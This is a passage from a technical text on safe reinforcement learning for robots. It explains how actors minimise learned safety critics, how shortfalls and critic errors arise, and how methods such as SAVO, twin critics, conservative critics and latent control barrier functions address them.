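Hard-coding the extreme actions is simpler, but it only works if the model behind them is right. Chen and colleagues tried this in their racing simulator with a safety controller, derived from a simplified car model, that brakes as hard as possible and steers towards the centre of the track. With this controller, a learning driver initially completed nearly 80 per cent of a lap, compared with just over 5 per cent without it. As the driver learned to go faster, full braking made the car lose its grip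 and spin, and the completed distance fell. The learned safety actor recovered more smoothly.

### Rare dangerous states

A search treats each state separately, but an actor uses the same weights for every state. In the earlier example with μ(s) = tanh(ws), the best actions are 0.5 at s = 1 and 1 at s = 2. If training uses only s = 1, the actor learns w = 0.549 and outputs 0.80 at s = 2. If s = 2 makes up 1 per cent of the data, the actor still outputs 0.80 at that state. If the two states are equally common, the output at s = 2 improves to 0.88, but the output at s = 1 worsens from 0.50 to 0.59.

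A real actor has many more weights, so it can fit different states more independently. But each state still contributes to the loss in proportion to how often it appears. If 1 per cent of the stored states are dangerous, just over half of all batches of 64 contain none. A steep critic can partly make up for this rarity by giving dangerous states larger gradients.

The usual remedy is to collect more dangerous data. Before training on the task, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately gathered violations, for example by starting the robot in different parts of a maze and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. They then trained the critic and recovery policy on this data for 10,000 steps. Without this pretraining, the system did much worse on the block-lifting task. Freezing both networks after pretraining reduced performance much less. The full data set for the task had 20,000 transitions,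 but 1,000 were enough for good results. In CrossSafe, the obstacle stood in the robot's path in about 70 per cent of training episodes.

Designers can also change how often the program draws each stored transition. On one benchmark, Chen and colleagues used prioritised replay, which draws transitions more often when the critic's score is far from its Bellman target. A dangerous state with an accurate score isn't drawn more often, even if the actor still chooses the wrong action there.

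None of these methods helps in states that never enter the buffer. Chen and colleagues found that their critic had not learned the values of infeasible states in the particle example, because episodes ended at the first violation. An actor trained on such data cannot reliably learn to limit the damage once a violation is unavoidable. For the actor to learn this, the simulation has to continue after the violation.

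### Learning from a solver's answers

An actor can also learn to imitate a slower solver or search, instead of following the critic's slope. The program runs the slower method on a set of states, stores the best action a* for each, and trains the actor to reduce the average of |μ(s) − a*|². The trained actor then produces similar actions more quickly. The actor in *CAQL* learned from the solutions of an integer program in this way. Lillicrap and colleagues describe a related approach, guided policy search, which computes good actions along a few trajectories using simple local models of the motion and then trains a network to reproduce them.

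Training the actor to match actions found by a search can help with local minima, because the search may find a distant action that the critic's slope does not lead to. It can also avoid the flat ends of tanh. If the program limits each action to between −0.995 and 0.995 and converts it back to a tanh input between −3 and 3, the actor can learn that input directly, so the gradient does not include the slope of tanh.

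However, the squared distance between actions does not measure harm. An error of 0.1 counts equally in every joint, though it may be harmless in one and cause a fall in another. Squared error is even more dangerous when it averages conflicting actions. If the search returns "left" in half of a group of similar states and "right" in the other half, minimising the squared error pulls the actor towards driving straight into the obstacle. An actor that follows the critic's slope would move to one side of it.

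The stored answers also become outdated whenever the critic changes, so the program has to keep repeating the searches during training. This loses much of the time the actor saves. Imitation is therefore most practical once the critic has finished training, when one search per state is enough.

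## Measuring and reducing the actor's shortfall

The actor shortfall is the critic's score for the actor's action minus the lowest score it gives to any permitted action in the same state:

Δ(s) = Q(s, μ(s)) − min over a of Q(s,a)

The shortfall is zero if the actor has found the critic's minimum and positive otherwise. Because it compares two scores from the same critic, a shortfall of zero does not mean that the critic is right. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) defines the same quantity for critics that predict reward, so its formulas appear here with the signs flipped.

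A shortfall can arise when the actor settles in a local minimum of the critic, or when sharing weights across all states prevents the network from giving each state its best action.

### An actor in a local minimum

Suppose that in one state the critic's score for a single action between −1 and 1 is

Q(a) = a⁴ − a² + 0.2a

The score has two dips, separated by a hump near a = 0.10. The true minimum is −0.396, near a = −0.75, and the other dip only reaches −0.114, near a = 0.65. If the actor's first output is 0.2, the slope there is about −0.17, so gradient descent increases the action until it reaches 0.65. The same happens from any start above about 0.10, which is 45 per cent of the range. The slope at 0.65 is zero, so further training leaves the shortfall at 0.282.

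Suppose a safety filter accepts only actions that score −0.2 or lower. The actor's action scores −0.114, so the system reports that no safe action exists, even though every action from −1 to −0.38, almost a third of the range, would pass. If the Bellman targets also use the actor's action to estimate the minimum, the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

A larger actor would not help, because the humps are in the space of actions and their shape depends on the task, however many weights the actor has. Jain and colleagues contrast this with ordinary neural network training, where the poor minima are in the space of weights and having many weights often lets gradient descent escape them.

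### An actor that cannot fit every state

Let the critic also depend on a state s between −1 and 1:

Q(s,a) = a⁴ − a² + 0.2sa

At s = 1 this is the critic above, and at s = −1 it is the mirror image, with the best action near +0.75. The best action jumps from one side to the other at s = 0, much as a car should pass an obstacle on whichever side is nearer. But a network's output changes continuously with the state, so an actor that is right at s = −1 and s = 1 must output a = 0 at some state in between. In every state, a = 0 scores 0 and some other action scores −0.25 or lower, so the actor's shortfall at that state is at least 0.25.

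For example, the actor μ(s) = −0.75 tanh(10s) is almost exactly right at both ends. If the states are evenly spread, its action fails the −0.2 threshold in about 8 per cent of them, all close to s = 0. Replacing the 10 with 100 reduces this to just under 1 per cent, but larger weights can only shrink the band of bad states, not remove it.

### Bounding the shortfall from both sides

The definition requires the true minimum, which is usually unknown. A designer can still bracket it:

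1. Freeze the critic and the actor, and choose test states. Dangerous states need a test set of their own, because an average over normal operation can hide large shortfalls in a few of them.
2. Score the actor's action.
3. Starting from that action, follow the critic's slope down to the nearest local minimum. If the score drops, the network has missed a better action nearby, so it fits this state poorly.
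4. Search the rest of the range with random samples, restarts, actions at their limits and perhaps cross-entropy search. If the score drops further, the actor was in the wrong dip.
5. Call the lowest score found U. The true minimum cannot be higher than U, because U belongs to a permitted action.
6. Compute a number L that the critic provably never goes below, as described in the next subsection.

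The shortfall then lies between Q(s, μ(s)) − U and Q(s, μ(s)) − L. In the quartic example, step 3 does not lower the score and step 4 lowers it by 0.282, so the local minimum accounts for the whole shortfall. With the tanh actor near s = 0, step 3 alone removes almost all of the shortfall. The split between the causes is approximate, since a poor fit can also put the actor on the wrong side of a hump.

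The bracket can also show whether a shortfall changes the system's decision. If the actor's score is above the acceptance threshold but U is not, the actor has raised a false alarm. If L is above the threshold, no action passes and the rejection is correct. If the threshold is at least L but below U, the bracket doesn't settle whether any action passes, so the designer has to search longer or find a higher L.

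### A lower bound from the ReLU units

For a ReLU critic, L can come from a convex relaxation, which replaces each bent unit with a set of linear constraints. Let v be the weighted sum that enters a unit, with values between M⁻ and M⁺, and let z = max{0, v} be the unit's output. If M⁻ and M⁺ have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off and needs no approximation. Otherwise, the graph of z is flat up to v = 0 and then rises with slope 1. A straight line between its two ends, (M⁻, 0) and (M⁺, M⁺), never passes below the graph. The relaxation allows every point in the triangle between the graph and this line:

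- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ v
- z ≤ M⁺(v − M⁻) / (M⁺ − M⁻)

The true output always satisfies these constraints, so minimising the critic over the triangles cannot give a result above the true minimum. This problem is the linear program obtained by letting the integer program's on/off variables take any value between 0 and 1. The error is largest at v = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −M⁺M⁻/(M⁺ − M⁻), which is 0.5 if v ranges from −1 to 1.

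The following critic has roughly the shape of the quartic:

Q(a) = −0.2 − 0.8z₁ + 1.3z₂ − 0.7z₃ + 1.1z₄

with z₁ = ReLU(a + 1), z₂ = ReLU(a + 0.75), z₃ = ReLU(a − 0.05) and z₄ = ReLU(a − 0.65). Its true minimum is −0.4 at a = −0.75, and it has a false one of −0.12 at a = 0.65. The first unit is always on. The coefficients of z₂ and z₄ are positive, so the linear program makes these outputs as small as possible, which gives their true values. It makes z₃ as large as possible. Since v ranges from −1.05 to 0.95 for this unit, the upper line is z₃ ≤ 0.475(a + 1). The relaxed critic is lowest at a = −0.75, where its score is

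L = −0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.475 × 0.25 = −0.483

Suppose the actor is stuck at a = 0.65, where U = −0.12. If the search finds a = −0.75, where U = −0.4, the shortfall is between 0.28 and 0.363. If the search finds nothing better, the shortfall could be anywhere from 0 to 0.363.

L can be computed faster in other ways. The fastest adds up the worst value of each unit, even when those values require different actions. Ryu and colleagues use a better method, which replaces each uncertain unit with a single straight line. For minimisation, this is the triangle's upper line if the unit's coefficient is negative, and a parallel line through the origin if it is positive. This makes the critic linear in the action, so its minimum follows from the signs of the coefficients. The table compares the bounds for the four-unit critic.

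| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Worst value of each unit | −2.465 |
| One line per unit | −0.802 |
| Triangles | −0.483 |
| True minimum | −0.4 |

The current harm, h(s), gives another lower bound on peak harm with no extra computation, because the worst harm from now on includes the present. If the designer replaces the critic's score with the larger of Q(s,a) and h(s), the minimum over actions cannot fall below h(s) either. This helps when the worst moment is now, for example when the cart is already rolling away from the wall. For the cart five metres from the wall and approaching at 3 metres per second, the bound is only −5, while the true minimum is −0.5.

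### Passing bounds through the layers

Building the triangles requires M⁻ and M⁺ for every unit. In the first layer, these values follow from the action limits. For later layers, the program could again add up the worst values, but this ignores that all units depend on the same action.

Suppose we add a second layer to the critic above, with a unit that receives v = z₂ − z₃. Since z₂ ranges from 0 to 1.75 and z₃ from 0 to 0.95, bounding them separately gives v a range of −0.95 to 1.75. Its true range is 0 to 0.8, because both units rise at the same rate once a passes 0.05. Minimising and maximising v over the first layer's triangles gives a much closer range of −0.12 to 0.92. This reduces the largest error in the new unit's triangle from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Ryu and colleagues also work forward through the network one layer at a time, but with the single-line bounds.

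The bracket widens as the network grows, because each uncertain unit adds error and each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. It also widens with the action range, because doubling M⁻ and M⁺ doubles the height of a triangle, and a wider range leaves fewer units that are always on or always off.

Better relaxations help only to some extent. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) examined a family of methods that relax a network layer by layer, and found that even the best possible member gave loose bounds in every case tested. The triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation that considers only a unit's v and z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets tighter bounds by also using the weights and the range of each input, which can exclude combinations that the triangle allows. Both papers concern verification,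 where the goal is usually to check whether small changes to an input can alter a network's answer. A robot's action range is often much larger than such changes.

Results from *CAQL* suggest that the bounds are loose on critics too. When Ryu and colleagues used the single-line bound in place of the optimised value in all Bellman targets, returns fell on all six tasks, for example from 849 to 407 on HalfCheetah, from 370 to 161 on Ant and from 703 to 333 on Humanoid.

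Splitting the action range can close the bracket. When we split the four-unit critic's range at a = 0, the third unit is always off in the left half, and the bound there is exactly −0.4. The bound for the right half is −0.132, so the minimum over the whole range must be −0.4. But splitting each of a humanoid's 29 actions in two would create 537 million boxes, so a program has to choose its splits carefully, as an integer-programming solver does.

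### Choosing the best of several actions

A simple remedy for a local minimum is to propose several actions and use the one with the lowest score. If the actor's own action is among them, the chosen action can't score worse than the actor's in any state.

The result depends on where the candidates come from. On the quartic critic, ten uniform draws include an acceptable action 98 per cent of the time. Ten draws from a normal distribution centred on the actor's action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost never do, because the nearest acceptable action is ten standard deviations away. Uniform draws become less useful as the number of action dimensions grows, so designers often train several actors from different starting weights. If each actor had an independent 45 per cent chance of ending in the wrong dip, three would all fail only 9 per cent of the time. But they all follow the slope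 of the same critic, so they may well end up in the same dip.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses this kind of selection with a critic trained on peak harm. It estimates V(s) as the lowest score among K candidate actions and uses this estimate to decide whether the system may pursue reward in that state. For a fixed critic, the estimate can be too high but never too low, so it errs towards caution. The paper notes that this caution does not carry over to the learned critic, because the estimate also enters the Bellman targets and so changes the critic.

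### Successive actors in SAVO

Jain and colleagues train additional actors specifically to find what earlier ones missed. Their method, SAVO (successive actors for value optimisation), chooses an action as follows:

1. The ordinary actor proposes an action a₀.
2. A second actor receives the state and a₀, and proposes a₁.
3. Each further actor receives the state and all earlier proposals, and proposes another action.
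4. The critic scores all the proposals, and the system takes the one with the lowest score.

The first actor follows the slope of the critic as usual. Each later actor follows the slope of a surrogate, a modified critic without the dips that earlier proposals have already matched or beaten. If τ is the lowest critic score among the earlier proposals, the surrogate is

Ψ(s,a) = min{ Q(s,a), τ }

On the quartic critic, suppose a₀ = 0.65, so τ = −0.114. The surrogate assigns −0.114 to every action that scores higher than this. It is therefore flat from about −0.26 to 1, which removes the dip at 0.65 and leaves only the dip containing the true minimum.

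Jain and colleagues prove that the number of local optima never increases from one surrogate to the next. Adding proposals never raises τ, and cutting a function off at a constant level creates no new dips. Dips that reach below the new τ keep their shape at the bottom, while the rest become part of the flat region. The count excludes this region, where no action is better than its neighbours. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an actor will find the remaining dips.

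The flat region has zero slope, so an actor whose output lies there would learn nothing. On the quartic, this region covers 63 per cent of the range. SAVO therefore trains another neural network to approximate each surrogate. It fits this network at two actions per state, the one the system selected and the one the current actor proposed. The approximation is smooth, so it usually has some slope towards the lower scores. The theorem covers the exact surrogates but not these approximations.

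A second theorem covers repeated training and selection in a problem with finitely many states. According to the main text, this process converges to the optimal policy, but the proof in the appendix shows only that the policy stops changing at an action that is a local optimum of the critic and at least as good as the other proposals. SAVO can therefore still have a shortfall, even in theory.

### Tests of SAVO

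Jain and colleagues added SAVO to TD3 and tested it on tasks that involved reward rather than harm. In four locomotion tasks (a hopper, a walker and two pendulums on carts), only actions inside randomly placed spheres worked normally. For the hopper and walker, any other action had the same effect as applying no torque. For the pendulums, invalid actions caused a push to the left instead. Doing nothing is often the best action for an upright pendulum, so if invalid actions had done nothing, an actor could have done well just by choosing them. Three other tasks, including a simulated recommender system with 10,000 items, had large sets of discrete actions.

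Over these seven tasks, with ten seeds each, SAVO did better overall than TD3, an ensemble of actors, cross-entropy search and sampling around a single actor. On three tasks with a simulated dexterous hand (opening a door, hammering a nail and turning a pen), it learned from less data than TD3. The researchers suspect that the critic is uneven on these tasks because small changes in a finger movement can determine whether the hand grasps an object or drops it.

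Better returns alone do not prove that the actor's minimisation improved, since SAVO also changes what data the system collects and what targets the critic learns from. To separate these effects, the researchers fully trained a system with three actors, then removed the two extra ones and let the first act alone. Performance dropped substantially with the same critic, so the first actor was choosing clearly worse actions than the critic could have identified. The test measures this loss in return, not as a shortfall in the critic's units.

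The approximate surrogates were important, especially in the tasks with discrete actions. A single actor that proposed all three actions at once worked only on the two pendulums. SAVO also leaves out the small random noise that TD3 adds to the next action in each Bellman target, because on an uneven critic the noise can mix up actions with very different scores. Putting the noise back made SAVO worse. But Zhang and colleagues suggest using this noise to make a safety critic more accurate, so the right choice may depend on how uneven the critic is.

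Additional actors also take time to run. The table gives results from the simulated-robot tests, in order of the number of actors.

| Number of actors | GPU memory | Return | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 619 MB | 1,108 | 0.062 s |
| More | 640 MB | 2,927 | 0.088 s |
| Most | 681 MB | 3,517 | 0.122 s |

The return roughly tripled and the inference time doubled from the first row to the last, while memory use rose by only 10 per cent. Most of the gain came with the first increase, and the benefit also levelled off with more actors in separate tests on a pendulum and a mining game. Korkmaz and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAVO, cite the extra computation and delay as drawbacks of the method. They add that even several actors may fail to represent how the best action changes from state to state. SAVO is designed to address local minima, so this kind of poor fit can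 remain.

### Random actors, resets and simple critics

Jain and colleagues found that SAC's random actor, without extra actors, escaped local minima only sometimes, and they conclude that a stochastic policy does not solve the problem. SAC beat TD3 on some restricted tasks but lost to it on the hopper and the double pendulum, and TD3 with SAVO beat both SAC and plain TD3. Adding a simple version of SAVO to SAC also improved its results on the double pendulum.

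By contrast, SAC did better than TD3 on every restricted task in Korkmaz and colleagues' later timing runs. Their restricted hopper had even smaller spheres than the one in the SAVO tests, so an easier task does not explain the difference. However, they used separately tuned settings for SAC from a public library. The two papers suggest that random actors can help, but not reliably.

Resets are another possible remedy. What a network learns early in training can hinder its later learning, so some methods periodically reinitialise it and retrain it on the replay buffer. Jain and colleagues tried this with TD3, resetting either the whole network or just its last layer every 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million iterations. No version beat TD3 without resets. We would expect this if the humps in the critic cause the problem, because a new actor still has to cross them. But they tested resets only in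 the mining game, whose actions are discrete, so the evidence for robots is weak.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that SAVO's gains are negligible when the critic has a simple shape. On the standard versions of the locomotion tasks, SAVO and most of the other methods did well. Plots of the critic for the standard hopper show a large region of good actions that an actor can reach by following the slope, whereas plots for the restricted hopper show many separate peaks. The plots compress three action dimensions into two, and the researchers warn that such compression becomes unreliable for robots with more action dimensions.

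### Shortfalls on safety critics

Direct measurements of the shortfall on safety critics are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Zhang and colleagues treat a score at or below zero as a practical estimate of safety rather than a formal certificate, because of approximation errors. The block-lifting comparison in *Recovery RL* comes closest to a measurement, but it does not separate the actor's shortfall from the benefit of the search's longer planning.

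*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) describes a method that trains the actor without following the critic's slope. It uses the fact that the best safety intervention is often bang-bang, meaning that each control is at one of its limits. The method probes the learned value function to estimate which limits are best, then trains the actor to reproduce those actions. Because the actor copies these actions, a hump between two limits cannot trap it. The resulting filter worked on racing tracks not used in training and on a physical model car. But bang-bang actions jump from one limit to the other as the state changes, and a continuous network fits such jumps badly.

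Whether SAVO would help a safety actor probably depends on the system and the control rate. If the action enters the dynamics linearly and the controller acts often, the true score is nearly linear in the action and has no false minimum, although errors in a learned critic can still create some. The main exceptions are states with two equally good escape routes, as when a car is heading straight for the middle of an obstacle and steering either way is better than going straight. At 50 decisions per second, one wrong choice does little harm, but an actor that keeps going straight will soon be too close to the obstacle to avoid it.

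## How minimisation exploits errors in the critic

An actor with no shortfall can still choose a harmful action if the critic underestimates that action's harm. A more thorough search makes this more likely.

### The selection effect

Suppose every action in a state is equally harmful, and the critic's score for each action is the true harm plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The score of any one action is right on average, but the lowest of many scores is too low on average, because the minimiser picks the action with the most negative error.

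In the last column of the table, the true harm of every action is 0.3 metres and σ is 0.2 metres. Every action therefore leads to a crash, so a safety filter that accepts scores of zero or below should reject them all.

| Actions compared | Average error of the lowest score | Chance that some action passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7% |
| 10 | −1.5σ | 50% |
| 100 | −2.5σ | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | −3.2σ | almost 100% |

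In this state, searching harder cannot make the system safer, but it makes the filter almost certain to miss the danger. When actions differ in harm, searching harder does find less harmful ones. If the true harms also vary with standard deviation σ, the lowest-scoring of 100 actions is about 1.8σ less harmful than average, but its score understates its harm by about the same amount.

A better minimiser does most damage when the critic is accurate for some actions and unreliable for others. Suppose the best familiar action has a true score of −0.5, which the critic predicts correctly. A weak search that considers only familiar actions will choose it and stay safe. Now add ten unfamiliar actions, each with a true score of 1 and a prediction error with standard deviation 1. Half the time, the critic will score at least one of them below −0.5, and a better search that considers them too will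 choose an action that causes a crash.

The bias also accumulates through the Bellman targets. Suppose the worst moment lies 50 steps ahead, and each target uses the lowest of ten scores with σ = 1 centimetre. Each step then lowers the prediction by about 1.5 centimetres, which adds up to 75 centimetres over 50 steps, or about 60 with a discount of γ = 0.99. This is enough to make a state with an unavoidable half-metre overrun look safe. When the cart is far from the wall, the lower bound from the present harm h(s) is too low to prevent this.

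### The same bias in an actor

An actor never compares a list of scores, but following the slope of a wrong critic has a similar effect. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove this for critics that predict reward. With the signs flipped, let Q̂ be the learned critic and Q the true score. Starting from the same actor, let μ̂ be the result of a small step down the slope of Q̂, and μ* the result of an equally small step down the slope of Q. Then, on average over states,

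Q̂(s, μ̂(s)) ≤ Q̂(s, μ*(s)) ≤ Q(s, μ*(s)) ≤ Q(s, μ̂(s))

The outer inequalities hold because each actor has followed the steepest slope of its own function. The middle one assumes that the critic does not, on average, overestimate the harm of μ*. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic's harm estimate for its own actor is either too low or exact. The argument uses only slopes, so it also applies to peak harm.

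Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training DDPG on two simulated walking robots. They compared the critic's average score over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes under the current actor, and found that the critic clearly overestimated returns. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the corresponding comparison for critics that predict a sum of costs. They found that the critics consistently underestimated costs in both methods tested, and they regard this as a main reason such systems break their constraints during training.

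A reward-seeking system partly corrects its own mistakes because it tries the overrated action, gets a poor return and stores the result. This may help explain why Jain and colleagues' more thorough optimiser improved returns. A safety critic can learn in the same way, but each correction may require a crash. A critic trained only on a fixed data set gets no such corrections.

### Why neural errors are not independent

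The figures in the table do not apply directly to a neural critic. A network gives similar scores to similar actions, so its errors on those actions are similar too. A thousand samples from a small region may therefore contain only a few independent errors, which weakens the selection effect. In the extreme case, where the critic is wrong by the same amount for every action, the minimiser still chooses the right one.

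A large action space has room for many unrelated errors. If errors became unrelated over half the range of each action dimension, the humanoid, with 29 dimensions, would have 2^29 (about 537 million) regions with separate errors. The largest underestimate would be about 6σ, slightly less than twice the figure for 1,000 actions.

The assumption of equal error sizes is even less realistic. Errors are usually largest where the replay buffer has little data to correct them. A ReLU network is linear beyond its last kink, so a slope that fits the data can carry the score far below the true harm at the edge of the action range. Repeated training on the same data doesn't average these errors out, and an actor that follows the slope moves towards them.

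### Twin critics and ensembles

The most common countermeasure is to train two critics from different starting weights. In TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues use the smaller of two predicted returns in each target. A harm critic needs the larger of two predicted harms:

y = (1−γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), Q̄₁(s′, μ̄(s′)), Q̄₂(s′, μ̄(s′)) }

The actor trains against Q₁ alone. Suppose it finds the action with the lowest of ten Q₁ scores, which is 1.5σ too low on average. The larger of the two critics' scores for that action is almost exactly right on average if Q₂'s errors are independent of Q₁'s, but still 1.5σ too low if both critics make the same errors.

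In practice, twin critics fall between these cases. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the critics share a replay buffer and depend on each other's targets, so in some states the second critic is even further off than the first. Taking the more pessimistic score at least never makes a target more optimistic than the first critic alone would. It also makes states where the critics disagree look worse, which steers the actor towards familiar states.

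The table gives the average return (higher is better) over ten runs of TD3 on four simulated robots, with and without two of its parts.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without twin critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

The second critic helped greatly on three robots and hurt slightly on HalfCheetah. It requires extra computation in every update. It also adds a bias, because the larger of two independent scores is 0.56σ too high on average for an action that the minimiser has not selected.

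With an ensemble of five independent critics, the largest score is about 1.2σ too high on average. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use the largest prediction from several cost critics to decide whether an action fits the remaining cost budget. If an action is predicted to go over budget by x, they multiply its chance of selection by e⁻ˣ rather than rejecting it, because the critics can still be wrong together. Their system's costs were equal to or lower than a strong baseline's on all five benchmarks, and its returns were higher on four. On the fifth, it was more cautious and had lower returns. The comparison tests the whole filter, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ensemble.

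Other recent work also applies pessimism to the cost critic. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute violations partly to biased cost estimates, so they use critics that predict a distribution of future costs. *COP-Q* (2026) describes two other methods, one that learns costs conservatively and one that combines pessimism about cost with optimism about reward.

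### Target smoothing

TD3 adds random noise to the next action in each target, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit of ±0.5 for actions between −1 and 1. The critic therefore learns the average harm over a small range of similar actions.

This works against narrow false dips. If the actor's action is in the middle of a dip 0.1 wide, only about 20 per cent of the noisy actions land in it, so the dip has much less influence on the target. But averaging barely reduces an error that covers half the action range.

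Smoothing also blurs real differences between actions. For the cart five metres from the wall at 3 metres per second, noise can only weaken full braking, to 92 per cent on average, because the noisy action is clipped to the permitted range. With one decision per second, the average margin drops from 0.5 to 0.29 metres, and the same loss can recur at every step. Fujimoto and colleagues see some benefit in smoothing, because the critic learns to give better values to actions that remain good after small disturbances. This is reasonable for a robot with imprecise motors, but if the only escape from a state requires a precise action, smoothing can hide it.

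### Critics that overrate unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build pessimism into the critic's training loss. Their critic predicts the probability of failure, and they add a term with weight w:

loss = w × (average Q over stored actions − average Q over the policy's actions) + ½ × average of (Q(s,a) − y)²

Minimising the new term raises the predicted harm of the actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for the actions in the replay buffer. Where the policy behaves like the data, the two effects cancel. If the network could set each score freely, the loss would be lowest at

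Q(s,a) = y + w ( π(a|s) / b(a|s) − 1 )

Here π(a|s) is how often the policy chooses the action and b(a|s) is how often it occurs in the buffer. With w = 0.05, an action the policy chooses five times as often as it occurs in the buffer gets an extra 0.2. An action it chooses equally often gets nothing extra, and one it never chooses loses 0.05. The critic's estimates are therefore pessimistic on average for the actions of the policy it trained with, but may be slightly optimistic for those of another policy.

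While collecting data, the system samples up to 100 actions from the policy and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk. Under the independent-error model, that action's predicted risk would be 2.5σ too low without the correction.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each updated policy fails with a probability of at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1−γ)²

The designer chooses the permitted failure rate χ. The sampling error is ζ, the amount of overrating is Δ, and δ limits how much the policy may change in one update. The last quantity, ε_C, is the largest average effect of the new policy's actions on the risk in any state. If γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term of the bound is about 1,400 ε_C. An ε_C of only 0.001 would then push the bound above 1, making it uninformative, unless the overrating offsets that term.

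The experimental evidence is more useful. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, with four random seeds, the method cut failure rates by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods and performed the tasks about as well or better. A baseline with an ensemble of critics also came close to zero failures eventually, but took longer. Stricter limits on failure slowed learning, and some failures remained even with the limit χ set to 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to critic errors early in training, when the estimate that the pessimistic term corrects is still poor.

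### Does pessimism leave enough room to act?

A pessimistic critic rejects some safe states and actions. If it underestimates clearance by 15 centimetres, a robot can't pass through a doorway with 10 centimetres of clearance on each side. These errors can also persist, because the filter blocks the actions that would reveal them.

Pessimism can also distort how a critic ranks states. Chen and colleagues trained three safety critics on random actions in two simple systems whose safe states are known exactly, then measured how well each critic separated safe states from unsafe ones. A critic with the conservative term consistently did worse than the ordinary failure-probability critic, and a critic trained on peak harm was almost perfect on both systems. The measure depends only on ranking, so adding the same amount to every score would not have changed it. The peak-harm critic had an advantage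 because it learned from distances, but the other two were both trained only on whether a failure had occurred, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

Defenders of pessimism can reply that accepting an unsafe action can destroy the robot, whereas rejecting a safe one wastes time. Fujimoto and colleagues add that overly pessimistic scores spread less than overly optimistic ones, because the actor avoids actions with such scores, which keeps the scores out of later targets.

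A designer can also limit pessimism to states near danger. Gao and colleagues argue that overestimating harm is useful there and mostly a hindrance elsewhere. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to new states that resemble them. It reduces this extra cost when the critic's predictions exceed the costs along actual trajectories. In their experiments, this led to far fewer violations with about the same task performance. The robot still has to visit some unsafe states before MICE can store them.

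Pessimism works well for a critic used only to train an actor. But a safety filter also has to judge actions proposed by another controller, and for those actions pessimism can replace one inaccurate score with another. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) make this point in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* and try to make the critic itself more accurate.

### LatentCBF: two faults in the training data

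Nakamura and colleagues work with robots that see through cameras. Their world model, a network that predicts what happens next, compresses each image into a list of several hundred numbers called the latent state z. People label images as failures or non-failures, and a network trained on these labels serves as the harm function. An actor and a critic then learn peak harm inside the world model.

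Most earlier filters of this kind switch to the safety actor whenever the critic rejects the task action. LatentCBF instead looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

Q(z,a) + ε ≤ κ ( Q(z, μ(z)) + ε )

where ε is a small allowance for critic error and κ is between 0 and 1. If the safety actor's action scores −0.45, with ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.85, the chosen action must score −0.39 or lower. The robot can thus use up at most 15 per cent of its remaining margin in one step. The rule needs accurate scores for many different actions, and the usual training doesn't provide them.

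One reason the critic makes errors is that its training data may not cover the actions it has to evaluate. If only the safety actor fills the replay buffer, the critic learns only what happens when the robot behaves cautiously. A safety actor that must not spill a bag of sweets may never grasp the bag, but the filter has to evaluate a task controller that grasps and drags it. The filter by Tabbara and colleagues also scores variations of the task action, so its critic has to be accurate for those too.

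The other reason is the failure classifier, which typically outputs nearly the same value for all safe states, jumps at the boundary and then stays flat. Suppose the cart's harm function is −1 in front of the wall and +1 beyond it. From five metres away at 3 metres per second, braking at 81 per cent or more avoids the wall. Ignoring discounting, every such action scores −1 and every weaker one scores +1. If the actor brakes at 50 per cent, the slope is zero and gives it no direction in which to improve. When the cart is further away, all actions score −1, so nothing triggers a filter until the last moment. Tabbara and colleagues describe a similar harm function, which converts a vision-language model's assessment of an image into one of two constants.

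### How steep the safety value can be

Nakamura and colleagues relate the steepness of the safety value to that of the harm function. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input. Let L_h and L_V be the constants of h and V. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one time step can stretch the distance between two states under the same action. If γL_f < 1, then

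L_V ≤ L_h × max{ 1, (1−γ) / (1−γL_f) }

For example, with γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1.005, the safety value is at most about twice as steep as the harm function. The condition is demanding, because at γ = 0.995, the value used in the experiments, one step may stretch distances by no more than half a per cent. Even the cart at 50 decisions per second stretches them by about 1 per cent, if we measure its state in metres and metres per second. According to the paper's appendix, the assumptions may not hold in latent spaces, and contacts between objects can make the bound weak.

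The bound also only limits how steep the safety value can be. It shows that a gentle harm function keeps the safety value gentle when the condition holds, but it does not show that a steep harm function must produce a steep safety value. The case against classifiers therefore depends on examples and experiments.

### The gradient penalty and mixed data

To smooth the harm function, Nakamura and colleagues borrow a loss from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator. Its three parts

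1. push the average harm of safe states down and that of failed states up;
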